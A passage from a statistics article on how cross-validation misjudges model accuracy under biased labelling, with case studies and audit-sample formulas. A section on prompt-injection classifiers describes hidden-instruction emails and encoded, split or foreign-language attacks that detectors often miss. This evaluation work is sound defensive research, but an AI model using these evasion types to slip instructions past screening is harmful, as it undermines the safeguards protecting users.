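- Ensemble variation ratio trains five networks and picks images on which they disagree.
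- Coreset ignores uncertainty and spreads the labels out so that no image in the pool is far from a labelled one.
- Random selection serves as the baseline.

At each stage Kanebako ran five-fold cross-validation on the labelled images and compared the average accuracy with accuracy on the collection's separate test set, averaging over five runs. With the four uncertainty-based methods, cross-validated accuracy was well below test accuracy. With random selection and Coreset there was almost no gap. (The paper's list of contributions words the direction the other way round, but its results section is explicit that cross-validation underestimated accuracy.)

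Five-fold cross-validation trains on only four fifths of the labels, which should lower its score a little whatever the selection method. This effect is just as large under random selection, where the gap is almost invisible, so the smaller training sets explain little of the understatement.

Cross-validation also ranked the methods incorrectly. On CIFAR-10, with half the images labelled, BALD gave the highest test accuracy and Coreset the lowest. In cross-validation, random selection and Coreset scored highest, and the uncertainty-based methods scored much lower. A user without a test set would have concluded that uncertainty sampling was doing harm, and might have dropped it even though it was producing the better model. A user collecting labels until the estimate reached a target would have labelled more data than necessary.

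The gap appeared on all three collections, though on SVHN it shrank once more than 30% of the images had labels. Kanebako attributes this to SVHN's lower diversity, which lets even a biased sample cover the collection fairly early. Training on randomly altered copies of the images raised the cross-validated accuracy but did not close the gap.

Kanebako's remedy requires no extra labels, because active learning has to start with a random sample when there is no model yet to choose the cases. The analyst trains the first model on that sample, then uses the sample only for validation and trains later models only on the actively chosen images. This reduced the gap for all the methods on all three collections.

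The gap grew as the initial sample shrank from 10% of the pool to 5% and 1%. Even at 1% (500 images for CIFAR and 732 for SVHN), the gap was no larger than under ordinary cross-validation. Some of the remaining gap is probably noise, because Kanebako plots absolute differences, so random errors in either direction count as a gap. With 500 images and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 points, and chance would produce a typical absolute difference of about 1.6 points in a single run.

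Kanebako assumes that the pool is a fair sample of the target population but acknowledges that real pools may not be. A random sample of a biased pool only estimates accuracy on that pool. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (2026) warns that actively chosen sets can stray far from the materials that matter in an application. It also describes a case where the starting data covered less symmetric crystals poorly. Active selection improved that coverage, and the resulting models did better than models trained on a random sample. If the target is materials in general rather than one database, the actively chosen set may be closer to it than a random draw.

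More recent work treats the bias as a known problem, though practice varies. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) studies labels chosen to test a finished model rather than to train one, and finds over 1,000 trials that a plain average over such labels gives a biased estimate of the model's error. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) recommends keeping a representative validation set apart from the actively chosen examples, but finds that studies almost never count the effort of labelling it, so a method that seems to need 500 labels may also need a labelled validation set.

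Cross-validation on the chosen labels is also still in use. *Adaptive Active Learning for Regression via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a system to decide which case to label next, and rewards it when the k-fold cross-validation error on the labels collected so far is low. It uses this reward to avoid relying on labels that a real user would not have. But the system could in principle earn a better reward by picking easier cases, and cross-validation would then overstate accuracy instead of understating it. The paper measures final performance over the whole pool, where picking easier cases would not help.

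### Labels that are too evenly spread

An estimate can also be too low when the labelled cases are spread more evenly than random draws would be, even if they are neither hard nor unrepresentative. This is the reverse of the cluster example, where every held-out case had close relatives in the training set.

If labelled points are evenly spaced along a line, a new case that falls between two of them is on average a quarter of the spacing from the nearest one. When LOO holds out a labelled point, the nearest remaining one is a full spacing away, four times as far. LOO therefore tests each model on a harder task than the deployed model will face.

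In *Weighted Leave-One-Out Cross Validation*, Pronzato and Rendas (2025) tested this on functions without noise, such as the output of a computer simulation. They placed ten points between 0 and 1 in five tight pairs, then gradually moved the partners apart until all ten were evenly spaced. LOO strongly underestimated the squared error when the pairs were tight and overestimated it when the points were evenly spaced. On a 10 × 10 grid, a polynomial model had an expected squared error of 0.418, and LOO's expected estimate was 3.373, about eight times as high. For a smoother interpolating model, the figures were 0.187 and 0.731.

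Experimenters often space their inputs deliberately. Weese, Smucker and Edwards (2025), in *The Use of Cross-Validation in the Analysis of Designed Experiments*, cite Leo Breiman's 1992 argument that cross-validation overestimates prediction error when the inputs are fixed by the experimenter instead of sampled. In their own simulations, with designs as small as 16 runs, LOO was still often useful for choosing a model, while k-fold cross-validation gave uneven results. Error estimates that are too high for every candidate model can still rank the models correctly. In Pronzato and Rendas's ten-point example, this held only on average. Over many random functions, the expected LOO error was lowest at a model setting of 6.7, and the expected true error at 6.6. For the one function they examined closely, the LOO error and the true error were lowest at opposite ends of the range of settings.

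Kanebako's Coreset selection also spreads its labels out, yet cross-validation estimated accuracy almost exactly. This is probably because the images were numerous and varied. On CIFAR, the average distance from an unlabelled image to the nearest labelled one had not started to fall even when half the pool was labelled, so holding some images out probably did not leave them unusually isolated.

### Pooled scores that LOO lowers on any sample

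The remaining source of understatement is the flaw that Austin and colleagues found in the AUROC, the ranking measure from the first section, when LOO pools scores from different models. This flaw does not depend on which cases get labels.

Suppose a labelled set has ten sick patients and ten healthy ones, and the inputs don't help predict who is sick. The sensible prediction is the share of sick patients in the training data. When LOO holds out a sick patient, 9 of the other 19 are sick, so the prediction is 47.4%. When it holds out a healthy one, 10 of the other 19 are sick, so the prediction is 52.6%. Every sick patient scores lower than every healthy one, so the estimated AUROC is 0, when it should be 0.5.

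Ordinary accuracy does no better on this set. A rule that predicts the more common class in its training data gets all twenty patients wrong. This is consistent with LOO being nearly unbiased, because that property concerns the average over random labelled sets. With eleven sick and nine healthy patients, the same rule would score 55%, and its average over all the sets that twenty coin tosses could produce is 50%. That averaging doesn't help an analyst who deliberately collects equal numbers of each class.

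The AUROC falls further the more a model relies on the average label. On pure noise, logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and a five-nearest-neighbour rule averaged 0.48. Stronger regularisation, which pulls a model's predictions towards the average, lowered the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.48 at the weakest settings to 0 at the strongest.

This can also distort the choice of model. When the task was to predict immunotherapy side effects in melanoma patients, the best AUROC under LOO was 0.817, with weak regularisation. After Austin and colleagues corrected the flaw, the best AUROC was 0.845, with much stronger regularisation.

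Their correction, rebalanced LOO, removes one more example from each training set, chosen at random from those with the opposite label to the held-out example. With ten sick and ten healthy patients, every model then trains on nine of each, so the share of sick patients in the training set no longer depends on which patient is held out. On noise, the AUROC returned to about 0.5. Almost the only drawback is that each model trains on one fewer example.

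On 49 real classification datasets, each cut down to 50 examples, the median AUROC of logistic regression was 0.74 under ordinary LOO and 0.81 under the rebalanced version. The gains were largest on difficult tasks, and models that were already close to perfect hardly changed. In four re-analyses of published medical predictions, AUROC rose by 0.005 to 0.021. For regression the fix is only partial, because there may be no example whose removal restores the average exactly. On noise, where R² should be 0, the median R² rose from −0.016 to −0.009.

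Other repairs are less dependable. Giving every fold exactly the same class shares also removes the flaw, but many datasets can't be divided that way. Rescaling each model's predictions afterwards can overcorrect. When one class was rare, rescaling produced AUROCs above 0.8 for a one-nearest-neighbour rule on noise.

This flaw lowers the score and biased labelling usually raises it, so the two errors can offset each other. Suppose a model's true AUROC on the target population is 0.74, but a fair calculation on the labelled set would give 0.81 because the set contains many easy cases. If pooling lowers that by 0.07, the difference between the two medians above, ordinary LOO gives 0.74, which is right only by luck. Rebalancing the folds would raise the estimate to 0.81, which is correct for the labelled population but 0.07 too high for the target. Kottke and colleagues saw a similar cancellation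 with a different estimator, which calculates accuracy from the model's confidence. It was too optimistic on a random sample but came close to the truth on a sample full of hard cases.

Such agreement is unlikely to last as more examples are labelled. Holding out one example shifts the average training label by about 1/n, so for a model that has found a real signal, the effect of pooling shrinks as n grows, while the effect of biased labelling remains. Comparing a pooled LOO score with one model's AUROC on a random sample of the target population measures both errors at once, so an analyst has to rebalance the folds first to see the effect of biased labelling alone.

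## How large has the overstatement been in experiments?

Fan and Davidson ran an early direct test in 2006 on five small datasets from the public UCI repository. They sorted each training set on its first input and deleted the first quarter of the records, but left the test set unchanged. This is a crude form of selection on inputs, because cases at one end of a single scale had no chance of getting a label. They trained a decision tree, naive Bayes, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM) on the remaining records.

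The table gives test accuracy followed by the LOO estimate, both in percent. The last column is the average overstatement across the four algorithms, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Decision tree | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | SVM | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 98.9 / 94.8 | 98.5 / 95.8 | 98.0 / 96.8 | 99.0 / 96.8 | −2.6 |
| Iris | 92.0 / 92.4 | 88.0 / 93.9 | 84.0 / 94.5 | 66.0 / 86.4 | +9.3 |
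| Pima | 73.5 / 69.2 | 72.4 / 76.8 | 75.0 / 77.8 | 72.0 / 77.0 | +2.0 |
| Vote | 97.0 / 95.1 | 91.8 / 90.8 | 97.8 / 93.2 | 99.3 / 94.5 | −3.1 |
| Wine | 55.6 / 74.6 | 55.6 / 76.8 | 72.2 / 71.1 | 66.7 / 77.5 | +12.5 |

LOO missed the test accuracy by 6.4 points on average. Its largest miss was 21.2 points, for naive Bayes on Wine. It was too high in ten of the twenty cases, mostly on Iris and Wine, and too low in the other ten, mostly on Breast and Vote. These errors partly cancel, so the average overstatement was only 3.6 points. (The paper's discussion reverses the directions, but its tables of scores are clear.) Ten-fold cross-validation did about as badly, missing by 6.2 points on average.

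LOO also did no better than a coin toss at choosing between algorithms, putting 15 of the 30 possible pairs in the right order. On Wine it ranked logistic regression last, although that was the most accurate of the four on the test set. Some of the 15 mistakes matter little. One is on the decision tree and naive Bayes on Wine, which tied on the test set, and on Breast all four test scores are within a point of each other.

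The deletion can't account for all of these errors. About three quarters of the test cases should resemble the records that stayed, and one quarter the deleted records. The LOO estimate for naive Bayes on Wine was 76.8%. If that accuracy holds for the first group, test accuracy should be at least 0.75 × 76.8% = 57.6%, even if naive Bayes gets every case in the second group wrong, but it scored 55.6%. The same reasoning limits how far LOO can understate accuracy. The LOO estimate for the decision tree on Breast was 94.8%, so getting every case in the second group right would bring its test accuracy to 96.1%, but it scored 98.9%. By this arithmetic, nine of the twenty gaps are larger than the deletion could have produced, including all four on Breast.

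Small samples probably explain much of the excess. The Wine scores are all eighteenths (10, 12 and 13 out of 18), which suggests a test set of 18 wines. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 18 cases is about 11 points. The Iris scores fit a test set of 50 flowers, and there the 20-point gap for the SVM is about three standard errors, so selection probably caused a good part of it. The published scores don't include the same comparison on the full training sets, which would have shown how much of each gap was noise.

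Two larger datasets already contained selection bias. One held records of donors to a charity, and the other held credit card transactions, with the last month used as the test set. LOO would have taken too long on these, so Fan and Davidson used ten-fold cross-validation, which ranked the algorithms correctly in 7 of 12 pairs.

### Two estimates that disagree on the same data

Fan and Davidson also used articles from six pairs of internet newsgroups. The task was to tell which group in the pair an article came from, using the counts of the ten most informative words. They trained on the earlier 60% of articles and tested on the later 40%, so any bias in the training sample came from the passage of time. In the pair on the Middle East and guns, the word "Waco" was common in the earlier articles and absent from the later ones.

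For the decision tree, naive Bayes and logistic regression, LOO was off by only 1.9 points on average. The worst case was the decision tree on the Middle East and guns pair, where the LOO estimate was 87.8% and the test accuracy was 79.7%. On the same articles, LOO was only half a point too high for logistic regression. The size of the overstatement on the same biased sample can therefore vary widely between algorithms, because they make their mistakes in different places.

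LOO and ten-fold cross-validation gave oddly different estimates of the SVM's accuracy. On the pair about the Middle East and electronics, LOO estimated it at 92.4% and ten-fold cross-validation at 75.4%. The two estimates differed by between 11 and 17 points on four of the six pairs, but for the other three algorithms they never differed by more than 0.7 points.

Selection can't explain this disagreement. Both methods hold out articles from the same labelled set, so both estimate accuracy on the same P, however far P is from Q. By design, they differ only in how much data each model trains on, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that this alone can bias a validation score. But if the extra tenth of the articles that LOO trains on raised the SVM's accuracy by 17 points, the final SVM, which trained on all the labelled articles, should have benefited too. It scored 78.3%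 on the later articles, close to the ten-fold figure. Changes over time are unlikely to have cancelled the benefit, since logistic regression did as well on the later articles as LOO estimated.

On these four pairs, the SVM's LOO scores are all within 0.4 points of logistic regression's, which suggests that the LOO runs used a different SVM setting or that the scores were copied incorrectly. These four scores account for most of LOO's average error of 3.6 points on the newsgroup data, and one of them is off by 14.1 points, LOO's largest error there. Without them, LOO would have ranked the algorithms correctly on every pair. The newsgroup results are therefore weak evidence that LOO is worse than ten-fold cross-validation under selection.

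### Classifiers that screen prompts

More recent experiments use much larger datasets that are biased because of how people assembled them. One example is the data for classifiers that screen a language model's input for malicious prompts, such as an email with hidden instructions to forward somebody's files. Real attacks are hard to sample at random, so developers pool whatever public collections exist. The labelled set then comes from a few sources, each with its own style.

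Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 collections with 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious, and merged two closely related collections to leave 17. Fomin ran each prompt through a language model and trained a logistic regression to separate malicious from benign prompts using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Fomin scored this classifier with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which mixed all the collections and split them at random, and with leave-one-dataset-out, which trained on all the collections but one and tested on the one left out.

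Fomin repeated this with four language models. The AUROC was at least 0.996 in cross-validation for all four. With a collection left out, it fell by about 8 to 17 points, to 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, and 0.845 and 0.829 for two sizes of Qwen-3.5. LOO would hardly have done better than five-fold cross-validation here, since it leaves even more of each collection in the training set.

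Six of the collections come with an official test split, drawn from the same source as the training prompts. The table below compares accuracy on those splits with accuracy when the whole collection was left out of training, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts tested in the two columns are not exactly the same.

| Collection | Official test split | Collection left out |
|---|---|---|
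| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron contains only ordinary business emails, so its second figure means that the classifier would have flagged 17% of them as attacks.

Part of the reason may be that the classifier can recognise where a prompt comes from. Eleven of the 17 collections contain only malicious prompts or only benign ones, so in those collections the source determines the label. Fomin trained a second classifier on the same activations to identify the source, and it was right 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five collections that contain both kinds of prompt when the collection was left out. When Fomin switched off the features of the activations that depended most on a single collection, the AUROC barely changed,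 so Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for helping classifiers generalise to new sources changed accuracy on left-out collections by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

The AUROC gaps may be somewhat too large. Fomin calculated the left-out AUROC by pooling predictions from 17 different classifiers, which can lower it, as Austin and colleagues described for LOO. The effect could be larger here because leaving out an entirely malicious collection changes the class balance of the training data more than leaving out one example does. Fomin gave the two classes equal weight in training, which should limit the effect. The accuracy figures in the table do not depend on pooling, and they fall by up to 25 points.

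These gaps may not match the overstatement for a deployed classifier. A left-out collection stands in for the target population because the classifier has never seen that source, but it isn't a random sample of the prompts the classifier will face. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on left-out collections ranged from 43% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of harmless ones, so any average depends on which collections happened to be public. It also depends on the language model. The classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent collection when it used activations from Llama-3.1-8B, and none when it used the smaller Qwen. Fomin notes that the gap will be too small if the collections were made in similar ways, and could be too small or too large if they don't resemble real traffic.

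### Attack types missing from the training data

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tested the same kind of classifier on 5,441 artificial prompts. The classifier was the language model DeBERTa-v3, trained further on these prompts. Most of the prompts imitate an application that asks a language model to process a quoted document, for example by summarising it. Akhi inserted a malicious or harmless instruction either inside the quotation or after it, so its position alone revealed little about whether it was malicious.

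When Akhi held back a random tenth of the training prompts, the classifier's accuracy on them was 100% in all three runs. The prompts came from shared templates, and 70% of the held-back ones shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Akhi then tested the classifier on 1,229 prompts with new documents and new instructions, including three types of attack absent from training: attacks in disguise (in base64, for example), attacks split into two pieces for the language model to reassemble, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy averaged 75.5%, compared with the 66% that calling every prompt malicious would have scored.

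Accuracy averaged 75.3% in a repeat of the experiment. It was about 95% on the 733 test prompts of kinds that were in the training data, and about 46% on the 496 of kinds that were not. New documents and wording therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and unfamiliar kinds of prompt lowered it by the other 20.

The 75.5% accuracy is low largely because Akhi made the unfamiliar kinds 40% of the test set. If they made up only 5% of real traffic, the same classifier would score about 93%, and the random split would overstate its accuracy by 7 points instead of 25. Nobody knows the real share, and attackers can change it at will.

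More labels from the same source did not improve accuracy, as one would expect from the cluster example. Accuracy was 76.2% with a quarter of the training prompts, 72.0% with half and 75.5% with all of them, and these differences are within the variation between runs. But adding 24 examples of disguised and split attacks raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test set of the remaining attacks of those two types and the benign prompts.

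That 96.5% was itself an overstatement, because all 24 added examples were attacks and the benign test prompts included no encoded or split text. Akhi therefore wrote 200 new prompts in unfamiliar encodings and split formats, half of them harmless. Adding the 24 examples raised the share of malicious new prompts that the classifier caught from 23% to 96%, but it cut the share of harmless ones that the classifier let through from 92% to 9%. Overall accuracy on the new prompts fell slightly, from 58% to 53%. As in the keyword example, selection depended on the label, because encoded text could enter the labelled set only if it was malicious.

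Akhi also tried the classifier, without the 24 examples, on 116 prompts that people had written, from the public deepset collection. It let all 56 legitimate prompts through but caught only 22% of the 60 attacks, for an overall accuracy of about 60%, well below its accuracy on Akhi's own prompts. The deepset company's classifier, trained on other prompts from the same collection, caught 98% of those attacks but wrongly flagged 332 of the 418 benign prompts in Akhi's data.

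### Essays by language learners

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found a similar drop on a task with no attackers. They collected 6,049 essays by foreign-language learners, from nine sources covering seven languages. Each essay had a proficiency level on the European scale, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. They passed the essays through seven language models and trained small models, called probes, to predict the level from those models' activations.

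They measured success by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large mistakes more than small ones. The probes averaged 0.587 when tested on a random fifth of the essays, and 0.379 when tested on a source left out of training entirely.

For comparison, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained a simple model on essay length, sentence length and word length. It scored 0.446 on the random split and 0.336 on unseen sources. The probes' average advantage over this model shrank from 0.141 on the random split to 0.043 on unseen sources. The random split would have misled a developer deciding whether a language model was worth its cost.

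The random split also ranked the wrong probe first. The probe that scored highest on it, at 0.740, used the largest Qwen model and fell to 0.473 on unseen sources. A plain linear regression on a much smaller model, E5-Large, scored only 0.640 on the random split but 0.520 on unseen sources, the highest of any probe. Each score comes from the probe's best layer, so they are all slightly too high.

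The drop is probably larger than most users would see. Five of the seven languages have only one source each, so leaving out the Estonian essays means grading Estonian without having trained on any. Few people would use a grader that way. Kappa also tends to be lower when the essays cover a narrow range of levels, even if the errors are the same size. In the Italian source, 775 of the 806 essays are at two neighbouring levels. Both effects apply to the three-fact model too, which may be partly why its score also fell.

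### Loan applicants whom lenders turned down

None of these studies had a random sample of its target population. Credit lending is one of the few fields where researchers have had one. As in the earlier loan example, a lender's past decisions determine which cases have labels, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this problem with bail, where nobody can observe what a defendant would have done if the judge had decided differently.

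The unlabelled part can be much larger than the labelled part. *Hidden Tails* (2026) includes data on 390,644 applications made to LendingClub, an American online lender, in 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, so no one knows whether the other 86% of applicants would have repaid. It also recorded credit scores and loan amounts differently for accepted and rejected applicants, so the inputs do not quite match.

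*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. A model that predicts that everyone will repay would be correct for 95.8% of the accepted applicants. Over all 9,780, its accuracy could be as low as 39% or as high as 98%, depending on how many of the 5,780 rejected applicants would have repaid. The bank turned down the people it thought most likely to default, so unless its judgement was useless, the true figure is below 95.8%, though the labelled data cannot show by how much.

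Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could measure the error because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, ran an experiment. Monedo normally used a statistical score to decide whom to approve, but it also lent to 1,967 people without scoring them, including many it would normally have refused. These people serve as an audit sample of everyone who applies. The data also cover 39,579 applicants whom Monedo accepted by score and 18,047 whom it rejected. Rejected applicants are under-represented, since Monedo historically accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants.

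Of the applicants Monedo chose, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 66% in the audit sample. A model that predicts everyone will repay would therefore be 61% accurate on the chosen applicants and 34% accurate on the audit sample, an overstatement of 27 percentage points.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on the accepted loans, using 2,409 facts about each applicant. They estimated its performance on other accepted loans and compared the estimate with its performance on the audit sample. The AUROC estimates were typically off by 0.123. That is a large error, because models trained on accepted loans reached an AUROC of about 0.80 on the audit sample and guessing gives 0.5. The estimates hardly varied from run to run, so the error was almost entirely systematic.

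The figure of 0.123 is a root-mean-square error, so it doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the estimates from accepted loans as overoptimistic. However, a model's AUROC can also be lower on accepted loans than on all applicants, because approval removes most of the obviously bad risks, who are the easiest to rank below the good ones.

In their simulation, testing on a biased sample clearly overstated performance on a different measure, the share of bad loans among the applicants the model rated safest. They generated artificial applicants, 70% of them bad risks, and simulated a lender for 500 rounds. In each round the lender accepted the applicants with the best scores, learned which of them repaid and retrained its model on all the loans it had made. When tested on the lender's own accepted loans, the final model appeared to let through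 only 1.4% bad loans, but the figure was 21% on a random sample of applicants.

Here the model had access to every fact that affected approval, so selection depended only on the inputs. Kozodoi and colleagues then let the lender override the model's decisions using a fact the model did not have, which makes the selection label-dependent. Averaged over the range from no overrides to overriding every decision, the estimate was 21 points too low. Selection on inputs was evidently enough to produce an error of that size.

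On Monedo's real loans, where the true share of bad loans was about 24%, the same measure was off by only 3.6 points. In the simulations, the error shrank as the lender accepted a larger share of applicants.

To measure the error, Monedo lent to 1,967 people without scoring them. This was expensive because about 1,300 of them fell seriously behind on their payments. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) cites the cost of such samples as a reason to find other ways to evaluate credit models. In *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection*, Banasik avoided this expense by finding a lender that had accepted virtually every applicant. The analysis could then treat some applicants as rejected and check the resulting models against what those people actually did.

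## How do you measure the gap by comparing biased and unbiased splits?

The direct way to measure the overstatement is to test the model on an audit sample, a set of cases drawn at random from the target population and labelled. If the audit sample is as large as the labelled set, the team can also train on it. That separates two effects of biased labelling, a misleading score and a worse model.

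### Three scores

Suppose a team has 200 labelled messages that it collected in some biased way. It draws another 200 at random from the target population, labels them all and computes three scores with the same learning algorithm:

- Score a is LOO on the 200 biased messages.
- Score b is the accuracy, on the audit sample, of a model trained on the 200 biased messages.
- Score c is LOO on the 200 random messages alone.

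Score a comes from a biased split and score b from an unbiased one, and the overstatement is a − b. Each LOO model trains on 199 of the same 200 messages, so the models behind the two scores are nearly identical and only the test messages differ.

The difference c − b is the accuracy lost by training on the biased data. Both scores use the same 200 test messages, and only the training data differ.

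It is tempting to compare the two LOO scores, a and c, because that takes nothing more than running the same procedure twice. But this changes the training data and the test data at once. Since

a − c = (a − b) − (c − b)

the comparison gives the overstatement minus the training cost. The more the biased labels harm the model, the smaller the problem looks. If LOO overstates accuracy by 10 points and the biased labels also cost 10 points, a and c are equal and the team sees nothing wrong.

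| Example | a | b | c | Overstatement (a − b) | Training cost (c − b) | a − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from five clusters | 100% | 52.5% | 69% | +47.5 | +16.5 | +31 |
| Labels from uncertainty sampling | 60% | 88% | 85% | −28 | −3 | −25 |
| The 200 messages | 91.5% | 77.5% | 84% | +14 | +6.5 | +7.5 |

The cluster row uses the figures from the earlier example. The uncertainty sampling row also uses earlier figures, except for the 85% for random labels, which is assumed. A team that looked only at a − c in that row would conclude that choosing uncertain cases had lowered accuracy by 25 points, when it had produced a slightly better model. Kanebako's cross-validated rankings of active learning methods went wrong in this way.

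Training on a biased sample can produce a more accurate model than training on a random one. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, trained one spam filter on 220 random emails and another on 120, of which active learning had chosen 100. The first misclassified 10.3% of all emails and the second 4.9%.

In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulated lending, both differences were positive. The estimated share of bad loans was off by 20 points, and the true share was about 6 points higher than with a model trained on every applicant, including those the lender had turned down. That model had several times as many loans to learn from, so sample size could explain some of the 6 points. But it had stopped improving after the first 100 of the 500 rounds, which suggests that most of the difference came from selection.

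### An interval for the gap

Suppose LOO on the biased messages gets 183 of 200 right, or 91.5%, and the model gets 155 of the 200 audit messages right, or 77.5%. The gap is 14 points. Treating every score as independent, its standard error is

√(0.915 × 0.085 / 200 + 0.775 × 0.225 / 200) = 0.0355

and the 95% interval is 14 ± 1.96 × 3.55 points, or roughly 7 to 21.

This interval allows for chance variation in both scores, so it describes the gap the team could expect if it collected another 200 messages in the same biased way. If the team only wants to know how wrong its 91.5% figure is, it can treat that figure as fixed. Only the audit score is then uncertain, and the interval narrows to about 8 to 20 points.

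The accuracy lost by training on the biased sample needs a different calculation because scores b and c use the same 200 test messages. Suppose LOO on the random set (score c) gets 168 right. If 140 messages are right under both scores, 28 only under c and 15 only under b, the loss is (28 − 15)/200 = 6.5 points. Its standard error depends only on the 43 messages where the two scores disagree, and the interval runs from about 0 to 13 points. Ignoring the pairing would give −1 to 14.

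### How many cases the comparison takes

The number of test cases on each side for a gap of d between accuracies p₁ and p₂ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the interval would exclude zero in 80% of such studies.

| LOO score | Audit score | Cases needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 91.5% | 77.5% | 100 |
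| 90% | 80% | 200 |
| 90% | 85% | 680 |
| 90% | 88% | 3,840 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases, so an audit of 100 or 200 cases can detect a large overstatement but not a small one.

The labelled set is often already fixed. If it has 200 cases and LOO gives 90%, the standard error of the LOO score alone is about 2 points. That is too large to establish a 5-point gap with 80% power, however many cases the team audits. With 400 labelled cases, an audit of about 1,360 is enough. Testing only whether the reported 90% is too high takes about 400 audit cases, whatever the size of the labelled set.

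### Why the interval is approximate

The formula for the standard error assumes that the scores are independent, which is true of the audit scores because they come from one fixed model and separate random cases. The LOO scores are dependent even if the examples are independent, because the models' training sets overlap and each held-out example helps train the models that predict all the others.

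Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no formula can estimate the variance of a cross-validation score without bias for every distribution of data. An earlier version, Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), splits the variance into three parts. One concerns examples held out in the same fold and disappears for LOO, which leaves

variance = σ²/n + γ × (n − 1)/n

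where σ² is the variance of a single score and γ is the covariance between the scores of two different examples. The usual formula keeps only the first term. With 200 examples, a correlation of just 0.005 between scores would double the variance. The data can't reveal γ, because something that pushes all 200 scores up together has the same effect on them as a better algorithm.

In the simulation by Bates and colleagues described earlier, the intervals from ten-fold cross-validation had to be about 1.6 times wider to be right as often as they should. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) checked the usual 95% intervals from five-fold cross-validation on more than 1,700 datasets for each of three algorithms. They contained the AUROC measured on held-out data only 55% of the time.

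Part of that shortfall comes from Roth's check, which used the score on held-out data as the true value. The held-out data were half of each dataset, so that score had about as much random error as the cross-validation score. This alone would reduce coverage to about 83%. Roth's intervals were also based on only five fold scores, and allowing for this raised coverage to 70%.

In the 200-message example, the correlation matters little. If the LOO standard error were 1.6 times too small, the interval for the gap would widen only from 7–21 points to about 5.5–22.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from the audit. Correcting for the correlation matters when the gap is small or the labelled set is much smaller than the audit sample.

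### What to keep the same

The difference between two scores measures selection only if nothing else differs.

Training size matters mainly for c − b. If the biased set has 2,000 messages and the random one has 200, score c comes from models trained on a tenth of the data, so c − b mixes the effect of selection with the effect of size. To match the sizes, the team can train on a random 200 of the biased messages. An unequal comparison can still be informative if the model with more training data does worse. Kozodoi and colleagues trained one model on Monedo's accepted loans and another on the 1,967 loans made without scoring, evaluating the second by LOO. The first had up to twenty times as many training loans but did worse on all four measures.

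Both splits must be scored with the same metric, computed in the same way. For AUROC, that means rebalancing the LOO folds first, because of the flaw that Austin and colleagues found in pooled scores. The choice of metric also affects how many cases are needed. The blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) gives the example of a group of voters that is 40% Democratic and three models that estimate the share at 41%, 44% and 38%. The models are scored by log loss, which depends on the probability each one gave to the actual answers. Telling the best model from the worst would take about 13,000 people from that group, even though an error of a few points matters a great deal in politics.

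A difference in class balance can create a gap by itself. Suppose a filter catches 70% of harmful messages and passes 95% of benign ones, wherever the messages come from. Its accuracy is 82.5% on a labelled set that is half harmful and 90% on a target population that is one fifth harmful. LOO understates accuracy by 7.5 points even though the filter does equally well on each class in both sets. Comparing the two sets class by class removes this effect, as does weighting the per-class accuracies to the same balance.

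The same people should label both sets under the same instructions, without knowing which set a message belongs to or what the model predicted. If annotators mislabel 5% of the audit messages at random but made no mistakes on the older set, a model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 86% of the time on the audit set. Mixing some of the old messages into the audit batch and relabelling them would expose such a difference in labelling.

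Annotators also need to label every audit message, including the unclear ones, because skipping hard cases brings back the selection bias that the audit was meant to avoid. If they skip 20 of 200 messages and the model is right on 155 of the other 180, its measured accuracy is 86%, but its accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 77.5% to 87.5%.

Audit rows that nearly duplicate training rows inflate score b. Roth copied test rows into the training data and found that this raised the AUROC most for decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules, which can memorise single examples. With 5% of the rows copied, the AUROC rose by 0.011 more for a decision tree than for logistic regression, and with 30% copied it rose by 0.064 more. Duplicates can therefore change which algorithm looks best.

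The team should remove copies that got into the audit sample because of how it collected the data, such as messages exported twice. It should keep relatives of the training cases that would also turn up in use. In the cluster example, 5% of the target population belongs to a labelled cluster, and removing those cases from the audit would lower b from the correct 52.5% to 50%.

Finally, the team shouldn't use the audit sample to choose a model and then report that model's score on it. When Roth picked the best of ten configurations by their test scores, its AUROC was on average 0.040 higher than that of a configuration picked at random. Some of this advantage is a real difference in quality, but luck plays a much larger part when there are few examples. The advantage was 0.115 with 50 examples and 0.039 with 10,000.

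### Recall by class

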